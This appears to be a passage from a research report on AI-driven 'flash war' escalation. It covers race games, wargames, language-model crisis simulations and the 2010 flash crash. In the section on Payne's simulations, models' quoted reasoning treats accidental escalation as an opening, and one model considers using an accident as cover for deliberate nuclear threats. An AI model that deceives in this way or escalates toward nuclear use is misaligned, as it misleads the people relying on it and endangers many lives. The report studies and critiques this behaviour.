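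5. Officers on both sides learn of the fight after it has spread. The exchange must move faster than they can notice it, understand it and stop it.

The exchange grows if each response is larger than the last. If each is 80% as large as the one before, the exchange adds up to five times the first shot and then dies out. If each is 120% as large, the tenth response is about six times as large as the first shot, and the exchange continues until the boats run out of ammunition or targets. A navy could prevent this by programming its boats to return less fire than they receive, but the same rule would leave them weaker in a real attack.

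Few malfunctions would reach the last stage. If each of the four later stages had a 10% chance of following the one before, one malfunction in 10,000 would reach it. If each chance were 50%, one in 16 would. A crisis can raise all four chances at once, because ships move closer together, commanders loosen the rules for opening fire, and tired officers take longer to understand what they see. Years of harmless malfunctions in peacetime are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis.

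Stopping an escalation is difficult even when officers have noticed it, because the side that stops first is exposed, as in Velez-Green's cyber scenario. In 1960, Schelling identified the same problem for two sides that go on high alert after an incident. He proposed that they plan a "synchronized relaxation" beforehand and keep observers ready to go wherever the other side invited them. Uncrewed forces would need similar arrangements, and the observers would have to verify software settings as well as ship positions.

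By then the shooting may have stopped by itself. Blue and Red would each have lost boats and perhaps sailors. Their leaders would have to choose between a settlement and a larger war, and their choice would depend largely on what they thought had happened.

### Accident or attack?

The fog of war includes uncertainty about whether an event was an accident or an attack. Suppose a detector that examines suspicious signals catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless cases. The chance that an alarm means a real attack still depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, so an officer who hears one could be wrong to conclude that an attack is almost certain.

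| Chance of attack before the alarm | True alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

An alarm is probably false on a quiet day, when the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, but the same detector's alarm is very likely real in a crisis, when the chance is 1 in 100. With the payoffs in Schelling's example, a player should strike once the chance of being attacked exceeds 50%, so it would ignore the alarm on the quiet day and attack in the crisis. If surprise were worth 0.95 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the quiet-day alarm would be enough to make the player strike.

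A crisis may also make the detector less accurate. With more aircraft in the sky and more jamming, the false-alarm rate might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the chance of attack is also 1 in 100, an alarm then means a 50% chance of attack. An officer who relies on the peacetime rate would still estimate 91%.

A second detector can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first, works independently and stays silent, the crisis figure of 91% drops back to 9%. But if both detectors use the same model or training data, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

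Nobody can know these error rates precisely for nuclear warning. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that engineers must train algorithms on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large collection of real ones. He also worries that a government that trusts its algorithm may employ fewer watch officers, and that those who remain may be less ready to doubt the machine than the Soviet officer who rejected a false warning in 1983.

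Better detectors would not remove the uncertainty about intent, because they can detect the Blue boat's shot but not whether anyone ordered it. Blue can call and explain that its software failed, but an aggressor would say the same to gain time. That excuse becomes more believable the more often autonomous weapons malfunction. A third country might also fake or provoke an incident, hoping the other two will fight. Schelling mentions this danger in a note on work by the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns.

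### How good is the rival's AI?

States are also uncertain about what a rival's AI can do. This uncertainty lasts for years, and it is a central theme of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. The political scientist Sarah Kreps notes in her chapter that states can count a rival's missiles but have no comparable way to measure its AI. Progress depends on data, private code and computing clusters, and companies do much of the work on their own timetables. States that cannot tell whether a new capability is for attack or defence tend to assume it is for attack.

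Another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A mistaken belief can therefore be as dangerous as a true one. A state might attack first because it feared that AI would soon help a rival destroy all of its nuclear weapons at once, even if AI could never do so.

Governments can also misjudge their own systems. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first overrate a new technology and later, after it has improved, underrate it. They are less likely to look for errors during the early hype, and later they may reject warnings they should believe. AI could therefore make the same task more dangerous in one decade and safer in another, even if the technology improved steadily.

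The two uncertainties reinforce each other. A government that suspects its rival has a decisive new weapon will think an attack more likely even before any alarm sounds, and will expect to lose more by waiting. In the alarm example, it both moves down the table and lowers its limit for striking.

### Why a state may delegate anyway

Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examines why states might not keep people in control, even though doing so could help avoid this danger. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the subject, says autonomous weapons affect deterrence because they can operate faster and can leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. States may have to give up some human control to gain that speed.

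Two states could each have reason to automate their defences and both end up worse off. Suppose that each sees a 1% chance of a real attack in the coming year, which would do it 100 units of harm. An automated defence would prevent 50 of those units, so its expected benefit is 0.5. But each automated defence also adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an accidental war, which would do each side another 100 units of harm. Automating therefore adds 0.3 to a state's expected harm for a benefit of 0.5, so both states do it. Each then faces an expected harm of 0.6 from the two systems for a benefit of 0.5, and both would be better off if neither had automated.

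If each state's forces can survive a first strike, an automated defence might save only 20 units instead of 50. Its expected benefit would then be 0.2, less than the loss of 0.3, so neither state would delegate.

This is close to Horowitz's main claim about nuclear weapons. He expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. According to *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, he expects leaders who doubt that ability to be more likely to automate. He also thought autonomy in conventional forces could be a larger risk to stability than automated early warning. Fighting at machine speed may bring victory or defeat sooner, and fear of a quick defeat is a reason to escalate.

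Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Scharre called the conflict between these demands the "always/never dilemma" in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A leader who fears that an attack would kill the commanders or cut their communications may automate part of the response so that retaliation is certain. That strengthens deterrence as long as the system never errs. James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) applies political psychology to accidental nuclear war. Psychology may also affect the choice to automate, since a government that distrusts its own judgement under stress has another reason to hand part of the decision to a machine in advance.

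Delegation is not inevitable. Horowitz acknowledges that the risks of AI could instead make leaders more cautious, and that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to test his theory against events. Scharre reports that many American officers want to keep humans in the loop, partly because they know how often these systems make mistakes. But he also thinks militaries will eventually adopt whatever works in battle. The officers' reluctance is therefore good evidence of how today's forces would act, but much weaker evidence of how a military would act after losing a fight to a faster opponent.

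### Missiles, ships and supplies still take time

Software can shorten the time it takes to decide but not the time weapons and troops take to travel, so it makes less difference when travel is slow. A missile launched from 20 kilometres away at one kilometre a second arrives in 20 seconds. A crew that needs a minute to decide will be too late, so only an automated defence can help. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and deciding a minute faster saves about 3% of that time. Moving an army across an ocean takes weeks. In these slower kinds of war, a state that can still retaliate after an attack gains little by responding before it has checked the evidence, and AI could help it check more sensors in the time available.

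The flash-war argument is therefore strongest for cyber operations and close-range defence, where most of the time an action takes is spent deciding. It gives little reason to think two armies could begin and finish a land war before their governments noticed.

A fast fight between automated cyber defences could still start a slower war between people. If the defences attacked each other's networks, they might disable some that also carry nuclear warnings or orders. Officers could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack, even though no one had fired a missile, and might have less than half an hour to decide what to do. Scharre notes that a major first strike could leave either the United States or Russia at a severe disadvantage, which gives both a reason to launch their missiles on warning, before the enemy destroys them in their silos. Schelling's remedy was to spend money on submarines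 and other forces that can survive a surprise attack. It would also work against AI-related false alarms, provided that the forces can still hide.

### Can militaries automate this much?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that AI is well suited to the speed and uncertainty of war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Current AI automates prediction, which here means filling in missing information. Commercial companies have made it work where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want. In war there are few examples to learn from, the enemy tries to corrupt the data, and commanders disagree about aims. AI also works best when the patterns it has learned change slowly, so it would perform worse if it made war faster and more changeable.

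Lindsay uses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s, as a historical case. Its supporters wanted automation because incoming missiles would leave people too little time to respond. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel and argued that nobody could make the software reliable, since its designers could not know the enemy's weapons and decoys in advance or test the system under realistic conditions. Soldiers normally repair faulty software in the field, but a missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for repairs. Lindsay concludes that AI will make militaries more complicated and more dependent on people, and he does not expect war at machine speed to arrive.

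Lindsay gives strong reasons to doubt that machines could run a war from beginning to end. But a flash war requires only automated responses at a few points where hostile forces meet, and he notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated modes for engaging targets. Shooting down whatever approaches, within a few seconds and a few kilometres, is the kind of narrow, well-defined task he thinks machines can do.

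Much of Lindsay's evidence also supports the earlier part of the argument. Software that cannot be reliable in unfamiliar conditions is likely to malfunction in war, and a complicated organisation may need longer to find out why. The disagreement is about whether militaries will deploy such systems anyway, and Lindsay gives reasons to expect that they will. He thinks contractors and military services have incentives to oversell AI, and that hopes for it in China and the United States create competitive pressure to invest.

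### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She draws the unusual conclusion that a faster race would help by shortening this period. Once AGI exists, she argues, governments could use it to simulate crises, forecast how a rival would interpret a move, and notice risks in their own plans.

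Whether a shorter period is safer depends on how dangerous each year is. Suppose a slow approach takes 20 years, with a 1% chance of war each year. The chance of war over the whole period is 18%. If racing cuts the period to ten years and raises the yearly chance to 1.5%, the total falls to 14%. If it raises the yearly chance to 3%, the total is 26%. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives reasons to expect a large increase. He argues that companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security, and that this does more harm as systems become more capable.

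The two also disagree about how much time speeding up could save. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, speeding up could shorten the ambiguous period only slightly.

Kreps's case depends even more on transparency. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs, but she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. A race therefore gives states a reason to hide this information. Without it, if one country built AGI, its rivals might be more uncertain than before, because they would know it had something new but have to guess what it could do. Shared forecasts would help only if they were right. Two governments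 relying on similar systems might make the same wrong prediction about each other, and she acknowledges that errors could build up over several steps of a decision.

### Does AI clear the fog or thicken it?

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may make the battlefield harder to see. AI can help a country deceive its enemy, and deception may increase uncertainty faster than better sensors reduce it. Many fears about AI and nuclear war rest on the opposite assumption, that AI will make the battlefield easier to see. Better analysis of satellite images and sonar might then reveal the submarines and mobile missiles that a country relies on to retaliate.

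Thicker fog of this kind could make war less likely. Suppose an attacker must find all 20 of a country's mobile launchers to avoid retaliation. If it has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, it finds them all 82% of the time. If decoys reduce that chance to 80%, it finds them all about 1% of the time. In the RAND collection, James Fearon similarly expects a well-prepared nuclear power to survive even an attack planned by AGI, because it can use decoys and random movements, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions.

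Uncertainty about where missiles are can discourage an attack, but uncertainty about whether an attack has begun can provoke one. A country might try to use AI both to hide its own forces and to improve its early warning, but its rival can use the same techniques. Software that creates convincing false submarines can protect the real ones, but it can also fill a warning system with signs of attacks that are not happening. A commander who knows this may distrust every alarm, including a true one. If the country's missiles are well hidden, that distrust does little harm, because the country can wait for the first explosion and still retaliate. If they are not, it must either act on an alarm that may be false or risk losing the means to retaliate.

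## Experiments with race games and simulated crises

Experiments put people or language models in the place of competitors and record their choices, which mathematical models have to assume. In a race game, players earn more by moving fast and taking risks. In a simulated crisis, players lead rival countries and decide whether to escalate.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had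 a 20% chance of ending, for an expected length of nine rounds. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they tied.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. A winner that had played Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

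These rules give the following expected earnings for one player, in points, if the race lasts exactly nine rounds:

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player is Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The player is always Safe, the rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

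At the two higher risk levels, two cautious players earn far more than two reckless ones. But a player can take the whole prize from a cautious rival by playing Unsafe in a single round, which adds little risk. At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two cautious ones, so Unsafe play in that group is not a failure to cooperate.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both were wrong. They expected players to be more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. Judging by the table, this may be because the higher maximum barely reduces the reward for a single Unsafe round. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

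The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But they took part later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

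### Do players copy a rival's haste?

The paper's main findings come from a search for patterns after the predictions had failed. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting from the second round. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest regression the coefficient is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so 65% of the time. (This applies to a player who has just played Safe and is in an average race position. Simpler versions of the regression give a factor of about 2.3.)

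Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that gives a weaker result. It allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play, and the factor falls to 1.3, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. Each player's move also depends on all of both players' earlier moves, so the researchers warn against reading the coefficient as the causal effect of a rival's last move.

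The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker still, despite the paper's title. If both players have just played Safe, each step of lead reduces the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.11). If a player has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead is instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Players often take the lead by playing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

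The rules may also encourage players who are behind to take risks, because only winners can suffer a setback. A player who takes risks to catch up and still loses is not penalized for them. A real military can suffer accidents even when it trails its rival. For example, a badly tested missile battery can shoot down a friendly aircraft.

The experiment tests the second step of the argument, from haste to weaker checks, but the same choice makes development both faster and less safe. It therefore cannot show whether people in a hurry would cut tests if they had other ways to save time. It also does not test whether rivalry causes the haste, because every participant had a competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competition constant to isolate the effect of risk, and they list this among the study's limits. They also review older experiments on contests, which partly address the effect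 of rivalry. People in those experiments tended to take more risk when it improved their standing relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the prize. The size of the effect varied with the setting.

The risk in this race was also private, since a setback hurt only the company that had chosen Unsafe. If the risk were shared, players might choose Unsafe even more often, because in Tan's model a shared loss does not deter competitors.

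### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the game with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with a human average of 56%.

GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, at 54%, but did not play like a person. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, while nothing in the state of the race predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, as would two players trying to maximise their joint earnings (see the table above).

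Neither people nor most of the models behaved as theory predicted. Pham and colleagues compared them with an evolutionary model in which players gradually adopt strategies that earn more. At its main settings, that model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People played Unsafe less often than predicted at 10% and 60%, and much more often at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to the human data only by assuming that players respond weakly to earnings and often choose at random.

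A language model can make a legal move in a game it does not follow. To check for this, Pham and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, a test with 685 questions:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating that state after a move | 22% |
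| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The test shows that a model's ability to repeat the rules is poor evidence that it can keep track of a game. The same doubt applies to a simulated war, where the state of play is more complicated. Larger and newer models may do much better, and the test does not show that any of the seven models misunderstood the race.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Armstrong and his colleagues, and later Gan, had calculated that more competitors would mean more danger. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily, but adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is a weak test of the prediction.

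### A human wargame with autonomous forces

Race games leave out the step from accident to escalation, because the players cannot attack each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which players could attack each other. People played the governments and commanded imagined forces that relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems. Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that China was the dominant power in its region in the scenario, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause escalation to happen just as fast.

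The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, published an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. It had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
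3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game.
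6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said that it would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. But the published moves look more like misunderstanding than a flash war. The American players could not interpret an order from China's AI. China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft may have seemed a minor step because nobody would die. People on the other side then decided to respond, and sank a crewed submarine. None of these moves began with a malfunction, so the game tests how a conflict grows under the fog of war more than how an accident starts one.

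RAND explains the risk of escalation by who makes the decisions and who is physically present in the fighting. The risk is lowest when people decide and machines fight, because there is time to think and losing a machine kills no one. It is highest when machines decide and people are aboard the ships. In the game, Japan and the United States were close to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one, but this left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves. If real commanders saw the same disadvantage, they would have a reason to delegate more to machines.

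Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. A government may likewise put its missile defences on automatic because the other side will notice, rather than to react faster.

This was a single game, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation cautions that results depend on who plays. Other players might have ignored the destroyer or offered talks after the cargo ship sank. Wong argued that wargames are useful for revealing possibilities people had not considered, rather than for prediction. She cited Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. The blockade by one ship is a good example of such a possibility. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended games with more scenarios.

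### Language models as national leaders

It is hard to gather enough officials to play the same crisis many times, but language models can replay it as often as researchers like. In an early study, Rivera and co-authors (2024) had models act for rival countries in simplified conflict scenarios. Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario. This pattern resembles an arms race, so it bears on the first step of the argument as well as the last. But it would be a warning about AI only if people in the same position would have armed less.

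In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and co-authors compared language models directly with people. They put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had the models simulate the players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They were also very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and they failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. *Human vs. Machine* tests escalation in a crisis that has already begun and does not address how the crisis came about.

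Kenneth Payne of King's College London thought that most such studies were too short or too simple to show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. He ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, for a total of 329 turns. In each game, two players each led a nuclear-armed superpower. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

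Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match it. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne also built accidents into the game. The program had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. The simulation therefore tests the last step of the argument more directly than RAND's game does, although it cannot show how often real systems would fail.

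The models made heavy use of nuclear weapons:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages for all-out war are less precise than they look because each model appeared only 14 times, 12 times against other models and twice in a single game against itself. Gemini's 7% is therefore one case, and GPT-5.2's 14% is two.

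Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but both of GPT-5.2's cases resulted from accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other, it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed area, and the program turned this into a full strategic attack. Some of Payne's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but his main text attributes both cases to the accident rule. The accidents were catastrophic because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far. Early in a crisis, the same rule might have turned a protest into a show of force.

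Payne's design cannot show how much accidents added to escalation overall. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and the three games without them are too few to separate the effect of accidents from differences between scenarios and players. Running the same games again with the accident rule switched off would give a much better estimate.

In private reasoning that Payne quotes, the models looked for an advantage in accidental escalation instead of trying to make clear that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude considered using an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear threats. A government facing such an opponent would have good reason to doubt its apology for an accidental escalation.

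The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their most accommodating move was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear-level moves, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

That failure of threats matters because states may automate weapons to make their threats more believable. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because humans have less control. But an opponent can believe a threat and still fight. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other highly credible, yet nuclear use began on turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. GPT-5.2 was also highly credible when it played itself, but that game lasted all 40 turns. With one game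 per pairing, it is impossible to tell how typical either result is.

Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every appearance and won 75% of its games against other models. Claude won every game against another model without a deadline, but only a third with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the likelier explanation.

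Even with a deadline 12 or 20 turns away, Payne's models could write out an assessment and a forecast before every move, so they did not face the time pressure of a flash war. They escalated despite having time to deliberate, so slowing them down would not necessarily have prevented the escalation.

### Small samples and small stakes

The players in most of these studies are unlike the people who would run a real race or a real crisis. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Of the players in the main analysis, 44% were South African and 11% Polish. They were not executives or officers, and they had about 20 minutes. The experimenters describe the race as deliberately simplified, and Pham and colleagues argue that it is valuable because it gives researchers control, letting them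 change one feature and watch the effect. That is a fair defence of the game as a test of a mechanism, but it is not a reason to expect a defence ministry to choose Unsafe 56% of the time.

Running a language model more times does not make up for a small sample, because the runs repeat the habits of a single player. Pham and colleagues sorted the race histories into 11 common patterns. Human histories covered all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. This lack of variety is a defect in a study that uses models to stand in for people, but it would be realistic in a study of what would happen if many headquarters relied on the same model.

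The players also had little to lose. The bonus in the race experiment could not exceed £5, and RAND's wargame and Payne's simulations put no lives at risk. This could bias the results in either direction. People may threaten more freely when the missiles are imaginary, but a leader who fears losing office or a war may take risks that a volunteer playing for £2 would not. Even imaginary deaths had some effect. Wong said the first ones "really raised the temperature" of the game. Payne notes that researchers can only approximate the pressures of a nuclear crisis within ethical limits, and he wants them to check simulations against known patterns of human reasoning. The need for such checks is also the best argument for repeating comparisons with experts like the one in *Human vs. Machine*.

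### Wording, and the role of the model

Small changes in wording can greatly change a language model's choices. Pham and colleagues presented the same race to Qwen as several different stories, keeping the rules and payoffs fixed. Its rate of Unsafe play differed from the rate in an abstract version by as much as 34 percentage points. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story affected Qwen's choices only if P meant Safe. In the models they tested with risk-related personas, changing the description of a company's boss from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, by contrast, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to play.

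Payne's scenarios contain similar cues. Some cast a model as a declining power whose allies might desert it if it backed down, and others as a rising power that might not get another opportunity. One of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. The models often repeated these phrases when they explained why they had escalated. Some of the aggression may therefore come from how the scenarios were written.

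In reply, Payne can point to an earlier tournament he ran with Alloui-Cros (2025), in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or exploit them. He sees close parallels between the models' styles in the tournament and in his simulated crises, even though the tournament used an older generation of models. This is good evidence that the differences between models are more than noise, but it does not rule out that the scenarios pushed all three towards war. To test that, someone would have to rerun the crises with neutral descriptions of the leaders and a clear reward for a settlement.

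Sensitivity to wording would also be a hazard in real use, because two staff officers might describe the same incident to the same model in slightly different terms and receive opposite advice.

A more basic objection is that armed forces are unlikely to let a general-purpose language model act as head of state. Payne replies that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for analysis and crisis advice, so they need to know how such models reason. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes reliance on such advice among the fears about AI and deterrence, since defence planners could come to depend on brittle recommendations that they cannot inspect.

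But an adviser's effect depends on the person who reads the advice, and Payne's simulations have no such person. An officer might immediately dismiss a recommendation for a nuclear strike but accept a slightly inflated estimate of the enemy's hostility, especially when tired or short of time. A better test would run the same simulated crisis, including a false alarm, with two groups of officers, only one of which had a model's advice. Comparing their responses would show whether the advice made officers more likely to treat an accident as an attack.

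## Financial flash crashes as evidence about flash wars

For years, competing financial firms have let automated systems trade against one another with real money. These systems act faster than anyone can follow, but researchers can study the trading records. No other field offers as much evidence about how rival machines interact at high speed. This evidence is mainly relevant to the last step of the argument, in which an error grows into something much larger.

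### The crash of May 6, 2010

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account of the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades electronically on a single exchange in Chicago, and one contract was then worth about $50,000.

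Prices had been volatile all day. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) attributed this largely to bad economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon there were few standing orders to buy, so even a modest sale could push the price down.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The program's target was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

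That rule makes sense if high volume means many buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold little for long, bought some of the contracts at first. They soon began reselling them, often to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

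Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute. The selling program sells 900 in the next minute. If other programs pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the selling program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. With so few buyers, the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that sales of only 1,100 contracts, worth about $55 million, produced this drop.

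An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to climb.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08, the E-mini and most shares had almost returned to their pre-crash prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

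### A crash without a malfunction

*The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, examines every regular E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. More than 15,000 accounts took part, and the paper classifies 16 of them as high-frequency traders.

The 16 high-frequency trading accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. While the price fell, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, over eight times what the high-frequency traders were willing to hold. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

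As the market fell, the statistical relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' buying and selling did not change significantly, though it did for slower traders who also bought and sold throughout the day. If the high-frequency traders' programs were behaving as usual, testing each firm's program separately on ordinary days would probably not have revealed the danger, which came from many programs running together in a thin market.

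The same behaviour can still do more harm in a thin market than in a healthy one. Kirilenko and colleagues were more direct about this in earlier drafts of the paper. In 2011, they wrote that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in the 2014 draft they wrote that the traders had "contributed to it". In the published abstract, they say only that the traders' trading pattern did not change.

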